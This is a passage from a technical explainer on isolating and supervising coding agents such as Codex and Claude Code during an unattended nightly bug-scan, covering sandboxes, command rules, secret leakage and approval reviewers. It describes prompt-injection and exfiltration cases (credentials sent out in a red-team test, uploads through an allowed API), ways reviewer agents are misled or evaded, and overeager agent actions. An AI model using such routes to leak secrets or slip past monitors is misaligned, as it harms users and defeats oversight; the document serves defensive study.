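Users who paired `untrusted` with a workspace-write sandbox do lose a confirmation step, because under `on-request` Codex no longer asks them before a command changes the project. None of the categories in the `granular` policy restores that step. Anyone who wants to confirm particular commands now has to write `prompt` rules for them.

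OpenAI dropped its own list of safe commands but kept the sandbox, which is consistent with the argument from effects but only weak evidence for it. OpenAI may have wanted fewer prompts or fewer settings to maintain, and it has continued to develop command rules. According to Releasebot, version 0.167.0, from November 2026, came with documentation for rules that require fresh approval from a person.

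When Crosley left `approval_policy = "untrusted"` in the configuration of Codex version 0.149.1, Codex stopped with an error message instructing him to remove the setting. A nightly job that still had this setting would therefore produce no report, which the team should notice, rather than run under a different policy without warning.

A similar setting, `trust_level = "untrusted"`, still exists and marks a project as untrusted. With the change that Crosley describes, Codex began to request approval for every command in such a project unless a rule allows it. This could be awkward for unattended work, because nobody can grant the request with approvals off, and an allow rule that satisfied the requirement would also take the command out of the sandbox. A team should check how its project is marked and do a trial run before relying on the job.

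### Where command rules still help

A rule can forbid an action that the sandbox cannot distinguish from a permitted one. Suppose the team later gives the agent a writable workspace and access to its Git server, so that it can fetch the latest code before it starts. A limit on network addresses treats `git fetch` and `git push` alike because both connect to the same server, but a rule can forbid `git push` by name. The strictest decision wins, so `git push` stays forbidden even if another rule allows everything that begins with `git`. Administrators can also impose restrictive rules on all their developers through `requirements.toml`.

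Such a rule still works by matching text. According to OpenAI's documentation, a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Codex splits a simple chain such as `git status && git push` into two commands and checks each one, so allowing `git status` doesn't also allow `git push`. If a script uses more advanced shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single command.

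OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because a command that fails to match one stays in the sandbox and the user loses only some convenience. But when a `forbidden` rule fails to match, the prohibition doesn't apply. A rule against `git push` therefore works well against accidental pushes but poorly against an attacker. Giving the job a login key without push permission is more reliable, because the server enforces that restriction however the agent writes the command.

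Rules also record what a team intended. Each rule can include a justification, which Codex may show in an approval prompt or when it rejects a command. OpenAI suggests that the justification name an alternative, such as a preferred search program, so the agent knows what to use instead. A rule can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. If the team keeps the rules in its repository, colleagues can see who added an exception and why.

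A team could put the same intentions in the agent's instructions, but the model might not follow them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* distinguishes such advisory guidance from permission rules, which the harness enforces, and treats the sandbox as a further layer. It argues that confusing these layers is the most common way to lose control of an agent. The handbook gives no figures to support that claim, but the distinction is useful. A permission rule is firmer than a request to the model, but it doesn't limit what a permitted program does once it is running.

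Finally, rules work without a sandbox. Roo Code, another coding agent, had no built-in sandbox in the version Li tested and relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands. When a Docker container blocks Codex's sandbox, OpenAI recommends using the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. A user's `prompt` rules still apply there, so they can protect things inside the container that the container's isolation does not.

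Claude Code and GitLab's agent platform both continue with a warning by default when their sandbox is missing. Since version 19.6, GitLab administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. For a nightly bug search, it is better to let the job fail, because falling back on a per-command allow list would bring back the problem of predicting what `pytest` will do.

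## What can an agent that may only read still expose?

Suppose the repository in the nightly job contains a `.env` file with the password to a test database. Commands in the read-only sandbox can't change that file, but they can print it, and the harness adds the output to the conversation with the model. If the agent then quotes the password while explaining a bug, everyone who receives the report has it, even though the run changed nothing on the machine.

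A read-only sandbox protects the integrity of files, meaning that nobody alters them without permission, but not their confidentiality, meaning that nobody learns their contents without permission. In Su and Wen's notation, the sandbox guarantees writes(P) = ∅, but reads(P) can still include every secret on the disk. The guarantee also doesn't limit where a command's output goes afterwards.

### Older models of the problem

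David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's 1973 model protects confidentiality. It gives every file and program a level of secrecy. A program may not read files above its own level, and it may not write to files below it, because that would let it copy a secret into a file that people without clearance can read. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses these rules to protect integrity. Its levels represent trustworthiness, so a program may not write to data more trustworthy than itself or read data that is less so.

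The nightly job follows Biba's rule about writing, since its commands can't write to any file, but it breaks his rule about reading because the agent reads third-party libraries. A hostile comment in one of those libraries can't make the agent damage a file, but it could use prompt injection to make the agent leave a bug out of its report. The sandbox also doesn't enforce Bell and LaPadula's rules, so the agent can read a password that only two people should know and put it in a report that twenty people receive.

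Butler Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem", also from 1973, is closer to the agent's situation. Lampson asked how someone could let an untrusted program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He pointed out that a program can leak data through files and messages, but also through outputs it is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services that the program's owner must see. The nightly job's bug report is the same kind of output. A program can also leak data through side effects, such as the load it puts on the machine, which Lampson called covert channels.

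Confidentiality is hard to guarantee under the strict definition that computer scientists call noninterference. Let S be the contents of the secret files and out(S) everything that people outside the machine receive from the run. Nothing leaks if out(S) = out(S′) for any two possible contents S and S′. A report that the database password is too short violates this condition, even though it doesn't quote any of the password. The team can come close to noninterference for a file that the run can't read, but has little hope of it for a file that the model reads and then writes about.

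### What the agent can read by default

Codex's read-only sandbox lets commands read any file on the disk that the user account can read. On a developer's laptop, that usually includes SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects. It also includes `~/.codex/auth.json`, which holds Codex access tokens when the user has logged in with an account. OpenAI tells users to treat this file like a password.

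The model may refuse to open sensitive files, but a refusal is much weaker protection than a limit in the operating system. In November 2025, forum user thomas34298 reported in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval* that Codex usually declined a direct request for a private SSH key, although the sandbox would have allowed the read. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, according to which users have to configure Codex if they want commands to read only the project.

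Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can then read the entire computer except certain directories, and Anthropic warns that the readable files include credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

Keys also reach commands through environment variables, named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Codex passes commands all of its variables except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). The filter removes `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which sometimes confuses developers whose tools then fail to log in. But it would let through `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. The filter has the same problem as the allow list, because a name is poor evidence of what a variable contains.

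Forwarding only the environment variables that commands need is safer than trying to recognise the secret ones. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an example that forwards only `PATH` and `HOME`. A test suite may need a few more. The team will notice a missing variable when it breaks a test, but might not notice a password that was forwarded unnecessarily.

### Where the information can go

A secret that a command has read can leak by several routes, most of which don't use the command's own network connection. The settings in the table are for Codex.

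| Exit | What can leave | Setting | Can the team close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt and everything the model reads | None while the provider hosts the model | No |
| Final message | Anything the model includes | `--output-schema` restricts the format | No, because it is the job's product |
| Logs and session files | Commands, messages and some output | `--ephemeral`, and no `--json` | Partly, since progress messages remain |
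| Telemetry | Tool results and other events | Off by default | Yes |
| Commands with network access | Anything a command can read | Off by default | Yes |
| Web search | Search terms, and requests to live pages | `web_search = "disabled"` | Yes |
| MCP tools | Whatever the agent sends to the tool | Remove the server from the configuration | Yes |

An agent that uses a hosted model exposes what it reads to the model's provider in every run. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic's API, or to another provider the user has configured, with or without a sandbox. Codex also has to send material to its provider, because the model can't process text it hasn't received. A team that may not share its source code with an outside company therefore needs a model on its own hardware. Other teams depend on their contract with the provider,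 and can reduce what they send only by limiting what the agent reads.

The final message is nearly as hard to control. With `--output-schema`, the team can make the agent return fixed fields such as a file name, a line number and a category of bug. This leaves less room for a password, but a bug report is much less useful without an explanation, and any free-text field can hold a secret. Lampson's warning applies even to a report without free text, since an agent could encode information in the line numbers it chooses. Leaking anything this way would be slow, and for an ordinary repository it makes more sense to limit who receives the report.

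Logs are easier to overlook because the harness writes them, and the read-only restriction applies only to commands. Codex normally saves a record of each session to disk unless it is run with `--ephemeral`. A password that a command printed could still be in that record months later, when a different program reads it. With `--json`, Codex also sends an event for every command to its output stream, which build servers often store where many colleagues can see it. OpenAI redacts user prompts from telemetry by default, but telemetry events for tool results include a snippet of the output.

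With Codex's default web search, the agent's query probably goes only to OpenAI, which already receives the conversation. Live search is riskier because a request for a page can send information to whoever runs the site. An agent looking for bugs in a repository can usually work without either kind of search.

Turning off network access for commands doesn't affect MCP servers. Codex requires approval for destructive tools, but this helps little because a tool can send out a secret without destroying anything. For example, an agent could leak a secret by including it in the search terms when it searches an outside issue tracker.

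### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to isolate both files and the network. If commands can reach the internet, a compromised agent can send out the user's SSH keys. If the network is closed but commands can write anywhere, the agent can gain network access by altering a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as a shell startup file.

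A read-only sandbox prevents the second attack because the agent can't alter the startup file. The first attack still works, because sending a key requires only reading it. For the nightly job, then, closing the network is the main way to protect secrets from the commands themselves.

The argument covers only what commands do. Anthropic went further in the same article and claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". That is too strong, because data can still leave through the model provider and the final message. Anthropic's later experience with an allowed address also casts doubt on the claim.

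Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case involving Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needed to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files through that API to an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by making the filter accept only requests that carried the session's own credentials, and concluded that allowing an address grants access to everything that address offers.

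OpenAI's example profile for read-only work with limited network access allows only one address, `api.openai.com`. OpenAI's API also accepts uploads, so a team that copies the example should consider whether it has a similar weakness. Anthropic also warns against allowing broad domains such as `github.com`, where anyone can open an account. By default, Anthropic's filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic and decides what to allow based on the host name the command supplies.

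Some settings open the network further than a user might expect. When a user enables network access in Codex but leaves the network proxy off, commands can connect to any address. Someone running Claude Code unattended might bypass its permission prompts. Sandboxed commands can then reach hosts outside the allowed list unless the user or an administrator has locked the list, for example with `strictAllowlist`.

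Anthropic's report also describes a test in which neither file access nor network access was effectively limited. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a defence that looks for text contradicting the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work here, which means blocking the connection and keeping the credentials out of reach. The test used a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, but the result is reason enough that a team shouldn't rely on the model to protect credentials it can read.

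### Rules that deny reading

Codex users can restrict reading with permission profiles, which set each path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. The `deny` value blocks both reading and writing. A more specific path overrides a broader one, and `deny` takes precedence when two entries name the same path. According to *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026), version 0.125 added rules that deny reading by pattern in April 2026.

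The team could list every secret and deny it, but it would have to know where all of them are. It is safer to start from nothing and allow only the project and the system files that common tools need, which OpenAI groups under the name `:minimal`:

```toml
default_permissions = "nightly-review"
web_search = "disabled"

[shell_environment_policy]
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME"]

[permissions.nightly-review.filesystem]
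":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 4

[permissions.nightly-review.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

In the earlier notation, reads(P) now lies within R ∪ D, excluding files that match the last line. The network stays off by default. The profile may block tools a developer has installed in the home directory, and tests that need temporary files will fail until the team adds the temporary directories.

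The last line still matches files by name, so it covers `.env` and `production.env` but not `.env.local`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how many directory levels it searches. A matching file below that depth would presumably stay readable.

As with the earlier profile for temporary files, the team has to remove `--sandbox read-only` from the nightly command, or commands will still be able to read the whole disk. It can then check the profile without involving a model:

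```
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile nightly-review cat .env
```

This should fail. The same test on a file in the home directory would confirm that the agent can't access the rest of the disk either.

Claude Code restricts file reads through two separate controls. Its `denyRead` setting applies to sandboxed commands, but the built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules instead. If a user denies `~/.ssh` only in the sandbox settings, the Read tool can still open files there that `cat` can't. Claude Code also merges the paths from `Read` permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a `Read` deny rule should cover both. The University of Vermont recommends that administrators set such a rule for paths Claude should never touch, because users can't override a rule set by an administrator.

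MCP servers also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do hooks, the scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session. Anthropic therefore considers its command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

### A file the compiler needs and the agent must not see

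Deny rules become much harder to write when the project can't be built without the secret file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes such a case at the University of Iowa, where Roy runs Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulator. Some of the simulator's files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read these files, but the agent must not, because anything it reads leaves the machine.

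Roy listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and classified each against the controls in his own set-up. The container covered none of them because the protected files were inside the project it made available. The agent's written instructions stated the rule in full but couldn't enforce it. That left the permission rules, which match the text of commands and paths, and the sandbox, which matches paths.

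| Which control covers the route | Routes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Ordinary commands that print or encode the file |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Indirect commands whose text doesn't match a rule |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The agent's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | Build steps, other compiler output, version history, MCP servers and hooks |

The sandbox did better because it doesn't depend on how the agent words a command, but it has other gaps. MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Git keeps old versions of a file in its own database, under names unrelated to the original path. The compiler needs permission to read the protected file, so the agent can see the contents by asking the compiler to print the file instead of compiling it.

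Roy inferred most of his classification from documentation and how shells work. He tested only two of the fifteen routes, both against decoy files, and Claude Code refused both. Nobody else checked his table. The counts describe one configuration and don't measure how often a leak would happen. His general finding is better supported, because the controls inspect commands and paths, and a rule that names either one can't specify which program will use the contents.

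He also recorded how his list of forbidden commands grew over five weeks, from 14 rules to 586 and from 10 command names to 145, while he was protecting the same two paths. The last revision fixed fifteen commands that the list had blocked for a directory but not for a single protected file, and added no new names.

One alternative is to keep the protected files under a second user account and let the agent request builds from it. This doesn't require administrator rights over the kernel, but an error message may reveal protected text by quoting the line that caused the error. If the second account returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't use the compiler's messages to correct its code.

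The nightly job is easier to protect because the build doesn't need the database password. The team can deny `.env` to every command, including the compiler and any build step, which should close two of the five routes that Roy's controls missed. Leaving out MCP servers and hooks closes two more. The fifth is the version history, where a deny rule for `.env` won't help if somebody once committed the file.

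### Keeping keys out of the job

The agent can't leak a key that is absent from its environment. OpenAI advises against setting `OPENAI_API_KEY` or `CODEX_API_KEY` for a whole automated job that runs code from the repository, since any test, build script or installation step in the job could read it. In the nightly job, only the harness needs the key, which it uses to reach the model. The team can therefore set the key for just the `codex exec` command, and the restriction on environment variables in the profile above keeps the agent's commands from reading it.

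On GitHub, OpenAI recommends its Codex action, which starts a proxy to hold the API key. Its sample workflow also sets `persist-credentials: false` when it downloads the repository, so GitHub's access token doesn't stay in the Git configuration, where the agent could find it. A separate job that later applies a change can have its own credentials.

Some commands need a credential, for example to download a private package. For these, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to approved requests as they leave. Claude Code can do something similar by giving commands a placeholder that its proxy replaces with the real credential. In both designs, a hostile command never obtains the credential but can still use it at the approved address while the job runs, so the credential should have few permissions.

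The simplest setup for the nightly job is a separate account or virtual machine with a fresh copy of the repository and no personal files. OpenAI warns that a malicious project in a container with full access can leak anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so the read-only profile is still useful there. The team should also search the repository's history for old passwords and replace any it finds, because a fresh copy normally includes that history.

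## How well do approvals work, whether a person or a program gives them?

Suppose the tests in the nightly job need a library that the machine lacks. The agent would have to download and save it, and a read-only sandbox with no network access blocks both steps. The team might want the library installed, but the installation could also be an attack if the agent took the library's name from a hostile comment in the repository. The sandbox blocks the installation in both cases because its limits don't depend on why a command runs.

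Unlike a sandbox, an approver has to judge whether the user would want a particular action, based on the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the action's likely effects. Codex can send approval requests to a person or to a reviewer agent, and both have now been tested for how often they let harmful actions through.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93% for prompts. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, where people approve prompts by reflex without reading them. The rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were harmful.

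In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers on their own laptops would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, though the people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who approve quickly anyway.

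Many developers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra rights.

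In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found little sign among 203 users of coding agents that conscientious developers resist approval fatigue. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, because heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more, and the gap remained.

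Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to check requests less.

### Requests that leave out what matters

An attentive person can still approve a harmful action if the request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, but the request doesn't show that the agent put raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

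*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval requests on 80 volunteers. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request contained | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
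| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information made a large difference, although the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to decide when they had more information. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests would take nearly half an hour, and few developers would keep that up. The volunteers made too few decisions to become very tired, so developers may do worse than the best result here over a working day.

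Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

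They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But 17 of the 23 people the assistant asked about reading private messages said yes.

In a third group, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved them 46% of the time.

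### How users avoid being asked

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by getting rid of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that frequent requests harm security at OpenAI. Some users switch to full access. Others write allow rules that are far too broad, and a "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with `python`. The rest keep the requests but approve commands they don't fully understand.

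Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Broad rules do more damage in Codex than the people who write them may realise, because an allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends narrow rules and gives `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, as a good example, though it has the same weakness as a rule for `pytest`. An approval given during a session can also cover more than the user intended, because Codex lets users approve a type of action for the rest of the session as well as a single action (OpenAI, 2026).

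A better way to reduce requests is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through with or without the sandbox, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment.

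### How Codex's Auto-review works

Auto-review replaces the person who answers Codex's approval requests with a reviewer agent. To use it, the team would have to switch approvals back on for the nightly job:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
approval_policy = "on-request"
approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"
```

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person. These include requests to run commands outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the writable directories, and some MCP tool calls and visits to new websites. The agent works in the same sandbox as before, and an ordinary `pytest` run never reaches the reviewer. Under the `never` approval policy, there would be nothing to review.

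When the agent asks to install the missing library, Codex pauses and starts the reviewer. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can read files to fill a gap in the context, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

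Under the default policy, the reviewer should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, making lasting changes that weaken security, or causing serious, irreversible damage. The reviewer can approve a risky action if the user clearly asked for it. A company can adapt the policy to its own systems, and individual users can write a local one.

If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. If the reviewer denies it, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the agent and tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a much safer method or stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent that the lack of an answer doesn't prove the action unsafe. The action presumably doesn't run, since nothing has approved it.

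A turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and select the action to retry it once. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's decision into account, but can refuse again.

### What OpenAI measured

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 reached its boundary. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests.

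The reviewer therefore approved 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that Anthropic considers a sign of careless users. Neither rate measures how good the decisions were. Measuring that requires requests known to be harmful. Real traffic inside OpenAI contains few of them, so Trębacz and colleagues also used synthetic cases. They measured recall, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denies.

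Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, where the agent goes too far in trying to finish the task. It was 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. Across all kinds of injection, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. OpenAI explains that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with that judgment. That may be right, but the lower figure then depends partly on what counts as serious harm.

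A reviewer with 90% recall gives less protection when an agent can try again. If the reviewer catches each harmful attempt with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − rⁿ. With r = 0.903, this is 26% for three attempts and 64% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again, but the calculation shows why Codex ends a turn after three denials in a row. An approval resets that count, so an agent that mixed harmless requests with harmful ones could get more attempts before it reached the second limit.

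Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Both human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect systems of this type ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also offers little protection against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. In the nightly job, for example, the reviewer would not check the final bug report for a password.

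### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and interactive sessions on every plan have started in it since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. A repository's own settings can't turn it on.

Auto-review covers only requests to cross a boundary, whereas auto mode also checks actions when there is no sandbox. In auto mode, tools that only read or search files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project, because developers can review those through version control. A classifier model decides whether to block shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Narrow allow rules let a command skip the classifier, but Claude Code ignores rules as broad as "anything beginning with `python`" while auto mode is on.

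Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. OpenAI's reviewer receives both. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade Anthropic's classifier to make a bad decision. Most hostile instructions come from tool output, so leaving it out protects the classifier from them too. However, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison for its reviewer.

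The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let more harmful actions through, raising the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A separate program scans tool output for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

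Other tests of auto mode have produced very different results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* is a second-hand account of an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. The remaining figures come from Anthropic.

| What the test contained | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
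| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's own sessions | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests involving servers and deployment | 81% |

The last figure is high partly because many of the risky actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. It still matters to a user who wants to know what auto mode as a whole will stop. The 17% figure is probably the best guide to ordinary mistakes because it comes from real cases, but there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

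In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People also have difficulty judging what a vague request permits, but when the request is their own, they can at least consider what they meant.

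Auto mode did far better than the testers in the study of 1,053 people. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. This supports using auto mode in place of tired people who click through prompts. Anthropic concedes that replacing a careful reviewer with the classifier could be a step backwards, and it still recommends that people personally review important changes to production systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advised users to keep running auto mode in isolated environments.

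Anthropic commissioned the one direct comparison with Auto-review from a company called Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about the reviewers, because most of the difference must come from the models. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average. The test also used a specially built browser connection and a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

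### Judging individual file accesses

A reviewer that judges a command before it starts can miss harmful actions, just as an allow list can, because `pytest` looks harmless whatever the tests contain. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that checks a program's actions while it runs, using seccomp to hold certain system calls until a supervisor program allows or denies them. If a test tries to delete a directory, the supervisor receives the operation and the path before the kernel acts.

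Even simple commands produce many system calls, so AgentBouncer can't ask a model about each one. It first checks for a decision from earlier in the run, then for a match in a list of 60 standing permissions, such as permission to run the system's own programs. It can also extend an earlier approval to a whole directory. Only the remaining calls go to a language model, about 8 of 28,167 decisions in an average run without an attack. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task, whereas asking the model every time would have taken more than 25 hours.

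AgentBouncer's model checks whether the access is safe and necessary for the user's task. It should deny unsafe access, however necessary it seems. When the need is unclear, the model must be more certain that the access is safe before allowing it. In one test, a tool described as a code-change checker also tried to delete a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its work.

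Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software bugs. Without protection, 99.41% succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced that to 10.59% overall, and to 7.06% for attacks hidden in the repository's own code, which come closest to the danger in the nightly job. Drift, a rival system that checks only the agent's tool calls, stopped none of the attacks hidden in the code. The comparison did not include Auto-review or auto mode.

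AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed, because most programs continued despite the block. Most of the successful attacks did something that isn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others added malicious code to a shell startup file. The model's input showed that the program was writing to the file, but not what it wrote.

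Joos and Pradel also ran the system without the model, so it denied everything outside the 60 standing permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.24% of the bugs, down from 72.94%. Most of that loss came from blocking the writes an agent needs to change the code. An agent that only reports bugs would lose much less.

### Fixed bounds and error rates

The experiment without the model shows how a sandbox differs in kind from a reviewer. If the kernel enforces the limit correctly, a read-only sandbox guarantees that no command P can change any files (writes(P) = ∅), however many harmful commands the agent tries.

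A reviewer has an error rate instead. Suppose agents send N requests, a share p of them are harmful, and the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful actions that run is then:

N × p × m

If 1% of 720 weekly requests are harmful and the reviewer misses 9.7% of those, the miss rate in OpenAI's test of overeager actions, about 0.7 harmful actions would get through each week, or 36 a year. The 1% is an assumption, and the real share could be far lower. It is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because the published tests measure misses on cases that researchers selected or built to be harmful, which doesn't show how often harmful requests occur in practice. An attacker can also raise the miss rate by studying what the reviewer lets through.

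The sandbox helps the reviewer by keeping N small, as in OpenAI's snapshot, where 93% of actions never needed a review. But once the reviewer can approve an escalation, the sandbox's guarantee that writes(P) = ∅ holds only for commands that stay inside it, and the safety of the others depends on the reviewer's judgement. Allowing escalations can be worthwhile when the agent has to install libraries or deploy software, since a fixed limit would stop that work. The nightly job only has to read code and report bugs, so by allowing them the team would give up a firm guarantee about its files for a few extra test results. The team would do better to install the missing library itself before the run.

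## What happens in an unattended run when nothing can be approved?

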